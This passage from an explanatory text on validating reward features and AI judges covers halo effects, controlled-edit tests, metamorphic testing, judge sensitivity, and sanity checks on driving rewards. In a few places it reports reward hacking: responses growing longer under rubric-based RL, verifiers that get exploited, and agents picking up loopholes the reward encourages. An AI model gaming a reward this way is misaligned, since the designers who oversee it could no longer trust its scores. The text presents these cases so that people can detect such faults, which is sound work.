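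3. The robot names the feature it is uncertain about, such as distance to the laptop, and asks for demonstrations that take it into account.
4. The program fits the reward again. For the named feature, it relies more on the new demonstrations, and for the others it relies more on the original ones.

The robot has to ask because the demonstrations alone can't show why a feature varied. In ASQ's model, the probability of a path depends on each feature φᵢ through the product βᵢθᵢφᵢ, where θᵢ is how much the person cares about the feature and βᵢ is how consistently the demonstrations reflect it. The product is close to zero if either θᵢ or βᵢ is.

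In simulation, ASQ started with ten demonstrations that neglected one of four relevant features, then requested up to five more. It outperformed requests about randomly chosen features in all four cases. Merker and colleagues also had 12 people teach a real robot arm. On a normalised scale, the learned reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the neglected feature. It worsened by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when the robot first showed people its current behaviour.

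The user study didn't test whether ASQ finds the right feature, because the robot always named the correct one. Most of the benefit came from weighting old and new demonstrations differently. Without that difference, the reward got worse by 0.017 even when the robot named the feature. With the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. However, naming the feature led people to concentrate on it when teaching and let the other features vary more, which could help separate features that had varied together.

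Merker and colleagues acknowledge that ASQ treats the variances of different features as independent, although features often correlate. ASQ could therefore miss the confusion between the person and the laptop, even if the robot had features for both. If the person always sits just behind the laptop, demonstrators who attend only to the laptop may also keep a steady distance from the person. Both features would then vary little, so the robot would have no reason to ask about either. Moving the laptop between demonstrations would give the robot a better chance of telling the two features apart.

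### When one impression colours every score

The person or model giving the scores can also make them hard to tell apart. In the *halo effect*, an overall impression influences the scores for separate qualities. The psychologist E. L. Thorndike suspected this in 1920, when he found a correlation of 0.63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voices.

Campbell and Fiske give a fuller example from a 1956 study by Mayo of 166 people. Peers' ratings of intelligence and effort correlated 0.66, while objective measures of the two correlated only 0.10. The peers' ratings of intelligence correlated 0.46 with the objective measure of intelligence, which would look like reasonable agreement if they had not correlated just as strongly with the objective measure of effort.

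A judge that scores several criteria at once might also let one criterion influence its score on another. If the arm moves smoothly, the judge might give it a high score for staying clear of fragile objects too. A correlation between the two scores isn't enough to show this, because work that is good on one criterion is often good on others.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to separate the two explanations using essay scores. A statistical model predicted each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the criterion. The *residual* is the actual score minus the prediction. If a judge's residuals for different criteria tend to rise and fall together, something beyond the essay's general quality links them. Sunkavalli measured halo as the average correlation between these residuals.

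In the first comparison, 12 language models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for a Brazilian national exam on five criteria. Their average halo was 0.264, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across models. For the human baseline, trained raters scored two sets of English essays. Their halo was between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other, with a pooled figure of 0.148. The models' average was 0.116 above the pooled human figure, and Sunkavalli had decided in advance to look for a difference of more than 0.10. The models seemed to show more halo than some of the human raters, but they had scored different essays, in another language, on other criteria.

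For a fairer comparison, Sunkavalli had the judges score the English essays on the same traits as the human raters and calculated halo for the judges and raters together.

| English essays | Human raters, analysed alone | Human raters, analysed with the judges | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.07 to 0.36, median 0.19 |
| Set 8 | 0.26 | 0.53 and 0.59 | 0.27 to 0.58, median 0.37 |

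This reversed the result. On both sets, no judge showed more halo than the human rater who showed more, and most judges showed less than either human. The human figures rose sharply although the ratings had not changed, probably because the analysis now estimated essay quality largely from the judges' scores. A halo figure therefore can't be compared with one from another analysis, even for the same raters.

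Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved until someone repeats the fairer comparison with a preregistered plan. The second comparison was run after the result of the first was known, and it might not have been run if that result had been clearly negative. The judges included Claude Opus 4.6 and several smaller models, so newer judges may behave differently.

A designer can reduce halo by having the model score each criterion in a separate call. When Sunkavalli tried this with six inexpensive models, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. The method took five calls per essay instead of one. A designer should also check that the separate scores still agree with a reference measurement, because a judge that scored at random would show no halo.

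### Do helpfulness, length and other qualities of text overlap?

Qualities of text can overlap in the same way. *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (2026) reports correlations between four scores for 11,892 answers by language models:

| Pair of criteria | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Practicality and safety | 0.63 |
| Completeness and practicality | 0.57 |
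| Completeness and safety | 0.27 |
| Correctness and completeness | 0.17 |
| Correctness and practicality | 0.11 |
| Correctness and safety | 0.10 |

The 0.63 correlation between practicality and safety could reflect a halo effect, or dangerous repair advice may also be impractical. A single overall impression is less likely, because it would have raised all six correlations, and those with correctness are low. But a smaller halo could still affect only practicality and safety. To find out, a designer would need to measure each of them a second way, such as by having a technician try the repairs.

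People's perceptions of a quality can also follow more visible features, such as length or formatting. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares how people perceived AI responses with measurable features of the text. Longer responses seemed more factual and informative (coefficient 0.09), while information density, which was meant to approximate factuality, had a coefficient of only 0.01. Perceived helpfulness was associated more with lists and headings (0.07) than with relevance to the prompt (0.01). Two text measures, coherence (0.09) and diversity of viewpoints (0.08), did match the intended perceptions.

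These associations are small, and they don't show that people were mistaken. A longer response may contain more information, and the measure of density may be poor. But a reward model trained on such ratings could learn a factuality score that rewards length.

Length can also grow when the reward comes from a rubric. In one experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Across 500 prompts and eight stages of training, longer responses satisfied more of the criteria that required something to be present, but length had almost no relationship with whether responses satisfied criteria that required something to be absent. The rubric could plausibly have caused the growth, since a longer response has more chances to include what a criterion requires, but these results don't prove that it did. Longer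 responses also contain more claims that could be wrong.

Length is easy to measure, so a designer can add it to the matrix for any judged criterion. If the judge's scores for "helpful" correlate more strongly with length than with people's ratings of helpfulness, the name is misleading.

### What if the properties really do go together?

Some properties are correlated, so a feature shouldn't be rejected just because it correlates with another. Campbell and Fiske, for example, expected ratings of "assertive" and "talkative" to correlate strongly, but still wanted evidence that raters could distinguish them. Two features should correlate about as strongly as the constructs they are meant to measure. In the invented matrix, people's ratings of the two distances correlate 0.45, or about 0.53 after correcting for unreliability. A correlation near 0.5 between the two programs would therefore be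 acceptable, but 0.90 is too high.

Correlations from ordinary conditions often can't settle how closely two constructs are related. Campbell and Fiske discuss a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used both verbal and pictorial questions. One analysis attributed 61% of the systematic variation to a factor common to all the scores. This factor might have reflected a real link between the two kinds of knowledge, since people with workshop experience tend to know about both, or it might have come from the multiple-choice format or some people's skill at taking tests. Campbell and Fiske concluded that nobody could interpret the factor without adding more independent traits and more different methods.

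An easier option for a robot's designer is to build scenes where the properties vary independently. The four scenes below combine a near or far wineglass with a near or far napkin.

| Scene | Distance to wineglass (cm) | Distance to napkin (cm) | Distance from fragile objects (cm) | Distance from any object (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 40 | 5 | 40 | 5 |
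| D | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Only scene C separates the two features. A program that confuses them would return 5 there instead of 40, but would be right in the other three scenes. A few scenes like C are enough to expose the error, which would go unnoticed in even a thousand scenes like A, B and D. The designer should look at the scores on scenes like C separately, because an average over all the scenes could hide the error.

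Even in this balanced set, the two correct distances have a correlation of 0.58. They can't be made fully independent, because the nearest object of any kind is never farther away than the nearest fragile one. The designer needs only enough scenes where the two features should give different scores, not a correlation of zero. Moving only the napkin makes the cause of any change in the score even clearer.

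The same approach works for text. A designer can separate helpfulness from length by collecting short answers that solve the problem and long ones that don't. To test for halo, the designer can include essays with excellent grammar and weak arguments, and essays with poor grammar and strong arguments. Such examples may be rarer in practice than in the test set, so they are better for finding confounds than for estimating how often the feature will be wrong.

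The designer can't build examples for every property that might vary with the feature, so they have to choose which ones to test. The other features in the reward are good candidates, because a reward that includes two versions of the same property may count it twice. Simple properties that a program or judge could measure by accident are also good candidates, such as the number of objects in a scene, the speed of the arm or the length of an answer.

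## Does the score change when the named property changes, and only then?

A controlled edit changes one thing in a scene, leaves the rest alone and compares the score before and after. If only a napkin is moved and the fragile-objects score changes, moving the napkin caused the change. A correlation can't show this, because it depends on which scenes the designer happened to collect.

Text has the same problem. Suppose a designer wants to know how strongly a reward model, a network trained to score responses, favours positive reviews. Comparing its average scores for positive and negative reviews would be misleading if the negative ones happened to contain more typos. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define the quantity the designer needs as an average treatment effect:

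ATE = E[R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0))]

Here y(1) and y(0) are two versions of one response to prompt x that differ only in whether they have the attribute. A language model can write the missing version. On several leading reward models of the time, simple comparisons gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than this method did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias towards long answers may result mainly from using simple comparisons.

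### What should each edit do?

The designer should write down the required response before running an edit. The feature is meant to return the shortest distance in metres from the bowling ball's surface to anything fragile. If that surface is 30 centimetres from a glass vase, the only fragile object on the table, the feature should return 0.30.

| Edit | Required response | What a different response suggests |
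|---|---|---|
| Recolour the vase | No change | The program recognises fragile objects by colour |
| Replace it with a steel copy of the same shape | Changes to the agreed value for "nothing fragile" | The program goes by shape, or by the word "vase" |
| Replace it with a ceramic copy of the same shape | No change | The program recognises only glass |
| Move it 10 cm closer | Falls by 0.10 | The sign is wrong, or the program can't detect the vase |
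| Add a second vase 50 cm from the ball | No change | The program averages or adds over objects |
| Add a second vase 10 cm from the ball | Falls by 0.20 | The program tracks only one object |
| Hide the vase behind a box | No change | The program measures distance from *visible* fragile objects |
| Rotate the coordinate frame, leaving the scene alone | No change | The code relies on one axis pointing a certain way |
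| Supply positions in centimetres | 100 times larger, or no change if the program converts units | The code contains a constant meant for metres |
| Use a ball with a radius 5 cm larger, centred on the same point | Falls by 0.05 | The program measures from the gripper or the ball's centre |
| Remove all fragile objects | Changes to the agreed value for "nothing fragile" | The program returns a number that also means something else |

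To fill in the middle column, the designer has to settle questions that the phrase leaves open. If the feature were meant to reflect the total danger in a scene, a second vase 50 centimetres away ought to change the score. A box between the ball and the vase also protects the vase, so someone could reasonably want a different score. Placing the box between the camera and the vase, away from the ball's path, avoids this problem.

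FLEX's sample program returns a penalty for coming within 40 centimetres of a fragile object. It fails several of these tests, revealing four faults that a designer could find without reading the code. With the arm 30 centimetres from the centre of one vase for a single time step, the penalty is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.10. Adding a vase 50 centimetres away halves the penalty to 0.05, so the scene scores as safer with two vases than with one. Supplying positions in centimetres reduces the penalty to zero. Using a larger ball doesn't change the penalty. The penalty is also zero whether the vase is removed or moved a metre away.

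Automatic checks on generated rewards are often much weaker. The system in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) checks that each program runs and that its output has the right shape and type. FLEX's sample would pass these checks. In a simulator, where positions and labels are data, most of the edits in the table take only a few lines of code.

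### Testing without knowing the right answer

Software engineers call this approach *metamorphic testing*. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced it for programs whose output is hard to check. One example is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, nobody can easily tell whether the answer is right. But if every link works in both directions, the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x, so the tester can swap the endpoints and run the program again. If the two distances differ, at least one is wrong.

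Such a rule is a *metamorphic relation*. In the notation of *Gimitest* (2026), a tool for testing agents trained by reinforcement learning, it has the form

rᵢ(x, y) ⟹ rₒ(P(x), P(y))

If the inputs x and y satisfy a relation rᵢ, the outputs P(x) and P(y) of program P must satisfy a relation rₒ. In the fourth row of the table, rᵢ is that y is the same scene as x with the vase 10 centimetres closer to the ball, and rₒ is that P(y) = P(x) − 0.10. The designer can check this without knowing the correct value of P(x).

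A correct program must satisfy these relations, but satisfying them doesn't prove that a program is correct. If a miscalibrated camera places every object 5 centimetres too far away, all the distances are wrong, yet every change in the table can still be correct. Checking one distance with a tape measure would reveal the error, so a designer needs a reference measurement as well as edits.

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues adapted the idea to language software with two kinds of test. An *invariance test* makes an edit that should leave the output unchanged, while a *directional expectation test* makes one that should move the output a certain way. They tried both on commercial services that customers were already using in 2019 to rate the sentiment of text. Switching one place name for another changed the result from Google's service in 20.8% of tests. Adding a negative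 phrase such as "You are lame." to a tweet made its rating noticeably more positive in 34.6%.

### Why one number is not enough

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, apply both kinds of test to judges. Let J(x) be a judge's verdict on an item x, and let Tx be the item after an edit T. An edit is *construct-preserving* if the correct verdict stays the same and *construct-changing* if it doesn't. *Invariance* S and *sensitivity* R are then two probabilities:

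S = Pr[J(x) = J(Tx)] over construct-preserving edits

R = Pr[J(x) ≠ J(Tx)] over construct-changing edits

Whether an edit changes the property or preserves it depends on the criterion. Swapping the vase for a steel copy changes the distance from fragile objects but not the distance from objects in general. The size of the edit doesn't matter, since changing "some" to "all" can make a claim false and rewriting a whole paragraph may preserve its meaning.

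These definitions need two adjustments for a feature that returns a distance. R counts any change as a success, so a program with the wrong sign could score a perfect 1. It should count only changes in the required direction and of roughly the required size. S needs a tolerance because a real sensor's readings of an unchanged scene vary. The designer can set the tolerance by scoring the same unedited scene several times and seeing how much the scores differ.

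Neither probability limits the other. For any s and r between 0 and 1, Chen and colleagues construct a judge with S = s and R = r. It keeps its verdict with probability s after a construct-preserving edit and changes its verdict with probability r after a construct-changing edit. The two rules never apply to the same edit, so they can't conflict. This imaginary judge has to be told which kind of edit was made, and a real judge isn't, but very simple programs that ignore the vase come close to the extremes. A program that always returns 0.30 has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that returns a new random number each time has S of about 0 and R of about 1.

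A high R is little evidence that a judge measures the construct unless S is high too. If a judge changes its verdict after 60% of construct-changing edits and 60% of harmless ones, its changes are no evidence that it detected a change in the construct.

Combining S and R in one number hides which fault a mediocre feature has. A feature at (0.9, 0.3) and another at (0.3, 0.9) have the same average and the same harmonic mean, but one might be missing most of the ceramics while the other responds to lighting, and these faults need different repairs. A single number can still exclude both useless programs. A plain average gives each of them 0.5, so a pass mark above 0.5 would exclude them, and so would the harmonic mean, which gives both 0. Chen and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that no such summary can separate valid judges from useless ones.

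A judge's S and R also depend on its cut-off, the smallest difference in scores that counts as a change of verdict. A higher cut-off raises S and lowers R. Suppose judge A always has S + R = 1, no better than changing its verdict at random, and judge B always has S + R = 1.05. A might score S = 0.10 and R = 0.90 with a low cut-off, and B might score S = 0.95 and R = 0.10 with a high one. Anyone comparing only R would choose A, although B has the higher R at any given S. For a fair comparison, the designer has to set the cut-offs so that both judges have about the same S.

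### Seven judges and overstated claims

Chen and colleagues measured both probabilities for seven language models in four domains. The construct was whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some edits widened a claim's *scope*, the range of cases it covers. Others raised its *strength*, how definite it is about those cases. In "The drug may reduce pain in older adults", changing "older adults" to "adults" widens the scope, and changing "may reduce" to "reduces" raises the strength.

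One family of models wrote the edits, a second checked them and a third judged the results. Three annotators then labelled all 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence was the original. They decided whether either sentence claimed more than the evidence allowed, and two annotators agreed on 85.2% of pairs on average. The researchers kept an edit only if most annotators agreed that it had the intended effect, which left 246 construct-changing and 96 construct-preserving edits.

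The researchers asked each judge for a grade and set the cut-offs themselves so that every judge had an S of at least 0.90. On average, the judges changed their verdicts after about 32% of the edits that should have changed them (R = 0.319) and after 5.5% of those that should not have (S = 0.945). They were responding to the construct, but they missed about two-thirds of the changes in it.

| Edit | Type | Verdicts that changed |
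|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | Scope | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring domain | Scope | 44.5% |
| Turn one observation into a general rule | Scope | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Remove the conditions of the observation | Strength | 37.9% |
| Add an intensifier, such as "substantially" | Strength | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge, such as "may" | Strength | 21.0% |
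| Reorder the clauses | Should not matter | 8.4% |
| Make the style more formal | Should not matter | 5.3% |
| Change the formatting | Should not matter | 2.9% |

Sensitivity averaged 0.383 for scope and 0.262 for strength, a difference of 0.121. It was higher for scope with all seven judges, though for one judge by only 0.003. Repeating the calculation on random resamples of the sentences (a bootstrap) gave a range of 0.052 to 0.189 for the average difference. The two groups overlap, because the judges noticed missing conditions, a strength edit, more often than two of the four scope edits. A different grouping, which the researchers thought of afterwards, explained 50% of the variation between types of edit, compared with 40% for scope and strength. The abstract also says that scope and strength respond in opposite ways when someone asks a model to be accurate, but Chen and colleagues did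 not run that experiment.

The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an R of 0.561, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, had 0.093. All seven were small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may detect more. Haiku was also the least repeatable, giving the same sentence the same grade again only 41% of the time, and the researchers needed a fairly coarse cut-off to reach the required invariance.

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) measured the sensitivity of judges before Chen and colleagues, who say they know of no earlier research that did. Its test set has 2,400 edited answers, of which 516 should have kept their scores and the rest should have lost marks. On average, the five models tested as judges missed more than half of the drops in quality. Some judges described the error correctly in their explanations and then left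 the score unchanged.

Newer models still miss many such changes. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat et al., 2026) tested judges on answers to school mathematics problems. GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash classified 96% to 98% of the original answers correctly. When a language model introduced faults into answers the judges had passed, the judges changed their verdicts only 41% to 68% of the time. Some of the misses may be due to the edits, since some edited answers may still have deserved to pass. DeepSeek-V4-Flash detected 48.6% of the faults written by Qwen 3.8 Max and 67.6% of those written by Kimi K3, although both generators used the same types of edit.

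Repeating a judgment didn't reveal these weaknesses. When Gemma 3 4B compared pairs of answers to search questions, it changed its verdict on at most 0.4% of repeated runs, but on 14% to 16% of pairs after an edit that preserved the meaning. Hassell and colleagues also edited the judges' instructions. Reordering a rubric's items changed 15.9% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores on one benchmark by more than the one point allowed, compared with 4.0% on repeated runs. One answer's score fell from 9.5 to 2.0 out of 10.

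### Why can a judge agree with people and still miss the change?

Designers often validate a judge by measuring its agreement with a public set of labels. Chen and colleagues tested how many of those labels a program could reproduce without reading for meaning. They trained three simple predictors: one used only the length of a response, another used counts of things such as punctuation and digits, and the third used short sequences of characters. None of the predictors saw the evidence or could work out whether a response was right.

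They examined five public sets, four of which ask which of two responses is better. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Label set | Labels reproduced from surface form |
|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench, votes by people | 67.4% |

The range of 55% to 67% doesn't cover the fifth set, HelpSteer2, because it rates responses one at a time. RM-Bench probably did best because it includes every answer in three styles, which makes style a poor guide to the label. RewardBench controls the length of the preferred answers to remove the advantage of long ones. As a result, choosing the shorter answer is right for 59.7% of pairs.

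Suppose a judge agrees with 70% of MT-Bench's votes. That looks well above the 50% expected from guessing, but it is less than three points above what surface form achieves. Chen and colleagues therefore propose reporting a label set's *validation power*:

VP = a_hum − a_imp

Here a_hum is how well people agree with the labels, and a_imp is how well the best simple predictor does, both corrected for chance. If VP is close to zero, even a very high agreement rate is no evidence that a judge measures the construct.

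None of the four sets is that bad. Surface form can't explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 84.9% of the MT-Bench verdicts in Norman and colleagues' study, even allowing for differences between the two samples. The results show that a modest agreement rate is weak evidence, and that agreement on such pairs can't replace a test with edits. They don't show that the judges rely on surface form, or that the labels are wrong, since a longer answer may really be better.

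The problem is much worse when the way someone produced an item also determines its label. In one set, made by some of the same researchers, the predictors were right for 99.6% of pairs. If a robotics designer rendered all the "too close" scenes in one simulator and all the "clear" scenes in another, a feature that measured brightness might match every label. Lee and colleagues made some of the failures in RoboRewardBench by cutting successful videos short, so it would be worth checking how well video length alone predicts the scores there.

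### Who decides what an edit should do?

Every figure for S or R depends on a decision about the correct response, and leaving that decision to a language model can hide the fault being tested for. In the study of overstated claims, the model that checked the edits detected the change in 24.1% of scope edits, which broaden a claim, but in only 8.8% of strength edits. An earlier version of the procedure kept an edit only if this model detected that the claim had grown. That version rejected all 12 strength edits that had passed the other checks. Using it would have left only edits that a model could already detect, making the judges look more sensitive than they were.

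Human annotators don't always agree either. When an edit renamed something more precisely, such as by adding a short description after "aerosols", one annotator usually thought the claim had changed and the other two almost never did. Chen and colleagues left out both kinds of edit that lengthened a sentence because the annotators agreed too little about them. Their S therefore doesn't cover padding, one of the surface changes that researchers most often suspect of influencing judges.

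It isn't always clear how an edit should change the score. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, deleted the question from the input of reward models that score solutions to mathematics problems. The scores changed little. When one such model picked the best of 16 solutions, its choices were on average 66.1% accurate without the question and 66.5% accurate with it. Xu and colleagues took this as a sign that the models don't really understand the problem. But a worked solution usually repeats the numbers in the question, so a good judge could often check it without seeing the question. Pairing a correct solution with a different question is a better test, because the solution is then wrong and its score should fall. That edit changed the scores more than deleting the question did, and changing the numbers in the question changed them most.

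### When an edit changes too much

An edit can also change something the designer meant to leave alone. When Chen and colleagues asked a model to lengthen sentences without changing their meaning, it added phrases such as "as is well known", which make a claim of their own. In one batch of 46 edits, most annotators thought the sentence's claim had changed in 67.4% of cases. Three rewrites of the instructions didn't solve the problem. A program that rejected any edit containing a phrase on a fixed list reduced that share to 10.9%.

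Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o corrected typos nearly every time it rewrote a text, whatever they had asked it to change. In one test, it rewrote film reviews so that they no longer began with a vowel. One review full of typos had a reward of −7.6 before the rewrite and −5.6 afterwards. A designer comparing the two would conclude that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. So the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to start with a vowel again. The reward stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewritten versions gave the correct effect, zero.

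The double rewrite works if the side effects are the same in both directions and add a fixed amount to the reward. Roboticists can use the same method on photographs. An image editor that turns a glass vase into steel may also sharpen the picture. Turning the steel vase back into glass and comparing the two edited pictures would cancel the sharpening, if the editor sharpens both equally.

A list of edits covers only the failures that someone imagined. A designer who had thought of turning the Lego brick upside down would probably have fixed the grasping reward before training the arm. Combining edits tests more cases with little extra work. The 11 edits in the table make 55 pairs, including some that matter in a real kitchen, such as adding a second vase and hiding it behind a box.

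Designers can also examine the feature itself to find what to test. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) uses *saliency maps*, which show how much a learned reward would change if each part of the input changed slightly. In a small grid world, the maps showed that the reward depended mainly on the picture after a move and hardly at all on the picture before it. Such a map might reveal that a fragile-objects score depends on the vase's shadow, which few people would think to test. The designer can then move the lamp, leave the vase where it is, and see whether the score changes.

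## Do the scores predict the outcomes the designer cares about?

Moving a vase can show that the fragile-objects score responds to distance, but not that trajectories with low scores end in broken vases. Most breakages might happen because the ball slips out of the gripper. To test predictive validity, the designer chooses an outcome, scores a set of trajectories with the feature and checks how well the scores predict that outcome.

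### Choosing the outcome

Breakages are the obvious outcome to check this feature against, but they may be rare. If the arm breaks something in one run out of 200 (an invented figure), 1,000 runs give only about five breakages. Near misses are more common, but they are defined by distance, so forecasting them tests whether the program measures distance properly, not whether distance is related to breakage. An owner's complaints can reveal harms nobody thought to list, but some owners complain that the arm is slow and others never complain. A sensible plan is to count breakages in a simulator, where they cost nothing, and confirm the result with fewer real runs using cheap crockery.

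The designer should choose the outcome before seeing any results. If someone tests the score against 20 outcomes it doesn't predict, and each independent test has a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% chance that the score will seem to predict at least one of them.

The outcome also has to be measured with different code from the feature's. Suppose the simulator counts a breakage only when the ball hits an object labelled "fragile", and the feature looks up the same label. If the plate lacks the label, both programs leave it out, so the forecast looks excellent even when the plate breaks. Counting broken pieces, or applying a force threshold to every object on the table, would avoid this.

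Timing can also make a score look more predictive than it is. If the score is the smallest distance over the whole run, it includes the moment of impact, when the distance is zero. The designer can avoid this by scoring the planned path, or by measuring distance only until one second before contact.

Finally, the trajectories have to vary. If the arm always keeps 30 centimetres away, there is no variation to forecast. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) suggests collecting trajectories from agents partly trained on different rewards, so that the agents behave differently. In a small grid world, the paper's measure of a reward's quality gave similar results with 12 such trajectories and with 1,200.

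### How often does the feature prefer the worse option?

A feature can be useful even if its exact values are wrong, as long as it usually gives the better trajectory the higher score. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measures this with *selection error*, the probability that a measure gives the worse of two items the higher score when their true values differ. A tie in the scores counts as half an error.

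Suppose four paths have true values of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and a feature scores them 4, 2, 3 and 3 (invented numbers). The best path has the highest score, so three of the six pairs are ordered correctly. The feature scores both of the worst two paths above the second-best one, which makes two errors. It also gives the worst two the same score, which counts as half an error. The selection error is 2.5/6 ≈ 0.42.

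This feature found the best path, but it is only slightly better at comparing pairs than a feature that always returns the same number, which would have a selection error of 0.5. For a yes-or-no outcome such as breakage, the designer can compare every run that broke something with every run that didn't.

Selection error weights all mistakes equally. Preferring an 11-centimetre clearance to a 12-centimetre one counts as much as preferring a collision to a safe path, so the designer should also look at which pairs the feature got wrong.

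### Would people rank the trajectories the same way?

Sometimes nobody can wait for the outcome, as with car crashes, but people can still agree about which of two trajectories is better. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, used such agreement to test published rewards for self-driving cars. It is one of their eight sanity checks, each of which looks for a particular problem:

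1. **Unsafe reward shaping:** the reward pays for a way of behaving as well as for results, with no guarantee that this leaves the best behaviour unchanged.
2. **Mismatched preferences:** the reward ranks two trajectories differently from people who agree about them.
3. **Undesired risk tolerance:** the reward accepts gambles that people would refuse.
4. **Learnable loopholes:** trained agents show a bad habit that the reward encourages.
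5. **Missing attributes:** the reward leaves out a result that people care about.
6. **Redundant attributes:** two parts of the reward measure the same result.
7. **Trial-and-error design:** the designer tuned the reward by watching agents train on it.
8. **Incomplete description:** the publication omits part of the problem, such as the reward function or the conditions that end a run.

Failing any of the first four means that the reward has a fault. The other four are warnings.

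For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a trajectory in which the car drives successfully until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. They assumed that everyone with a stake would prefer the parked car. Of the ten publications they studied most closely, nine gave enough information to calculate the total reward for both trajectories, and in seven of those nine, the crash had the higher total.

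Suppose a reward gives a car 1 point per metre of progress and deducts 100 for a crash. On a one-kilometre trip, a car that crashes halfway scores 500 − 100 = 400 points, while a parked car scores 0. Raising the penalty to 600 would put the parked car ahead on that trip, but on a ten-kilometre trip a car that crashes halfway would still score 5,000 − 600 = 4,400. The designer therefore has to compare the scores on long trips as well as short ones.

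The two rewards that passed had a different problem, which the third check revealed. Muslimani and colleagues illustrate it with a reward that gives 10 to a successful drive, 0 to a parked car and −50 to a crash. These three are in the right order. But a car that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward prefers it to a parked car. If p is the probability of success at which driving and parking are equally good, then

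10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 5/6. The reward therefore favours driving until the car crashes more than once in six trips. If each trip is ten kilometres and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 55 kilometres.

Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the nine published rewards. Even by the strictest reward's standard, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States and still be acceptable. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where the comparison is unfair. A realistic crash penalty could teach a beginner never to move, so Knox and colleagues suggest starting training with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

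These checks apply to the whole reward, so a failure doesn't show which part is wrong. In the invented example, progress and crashes are both measured correctly, but the crash penalty is too small. To test a single feature, the designer needs pairs of trajectories that differ only in that feature, such as two paths of equal length and speed that pass a plate at different distances.

A feature can also match its name and still predict outcomes poorly. Of the 19 publications that Knox and colleagues surveyed, 13 used reward functions that clearly rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. Lane changes are easy to count correctly, but a car that avoids them may fail to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

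Muslimani and colleagues turned the ranking check into a number, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. It runs from −1 to 1, and without ties it equals one minus twice the selection error. In the driving example, people would probably prefer the parked car to the one that crashes 10% of the time. If so, the reward misranks one of the six pairs, and its coefficient is 1 − 2/6 ≈ 0.67.

In a test of the coefficient, 11 people with reinforcement learning experience chose between pairs of rewards for a simulated creature that has to eat and drink. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% with it. But the "expert" ranking behind the coefficient came from the same measure of success that later decided which agents were better. The experiment therefore shows that a correct ranking helps people choose a reward, but it did not test whether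 a real expert's ranking would be correct.

### Training on faulty scores when the true quality is known

A designer rarely knows the true quality of every answer or trajectory. Arunkumar and colleagues found a task where a program can calculate that quality. They generated sets of rules that determine whether an AI agent may use a tool, for example to send an email containing personal data. Each decision depends on up to ten facts, such as the tool and the user's role, and these facts can combine in 124,416 ways. A language model then has to explain the decision.

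For every decision, the program finds each *minimal sufficient reason*, a set of facts that settles the decision whatever the other facts are, but would not if any fact were removed from it. A good explanation cites the facts in such a reason and no irrelevant ones. The true reward combines precision (the share of cited facts that matter) with recall (how much of a reason the explanation covers), and subtracts penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

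The researchers then built seven kinds of degraded *verifier*, the program or model that scores explanations during training. They trained a four-billion-parameter model with each, while the exact program scored the same explanations without affecting training. True quality started at 0.731. If the table gives two results for a setting, they come from two training runs.

| Verifier | Its fault | Selection error | Usual direction of error | True quality after training |
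|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, for comparison | None | 0 | None | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Checks that the cited facts settle the decision, ignores padding | 0.209 | Too high | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Recall only | Checks that a reason is covered, ignores padding | 0.193 | Too high | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks the decision, ignores the reasons | 0.453 | Too high | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% | Misreads 5% of facts as cited or not cited | 0.080 | Too low | 0.821 |
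| Noise, 15% | Misreads 15% | 0.192 | Too low | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | Misreads 30% | 0.351 | Too low | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses similar facts | 0.036 | Too high | 0.844 and 0.806 |
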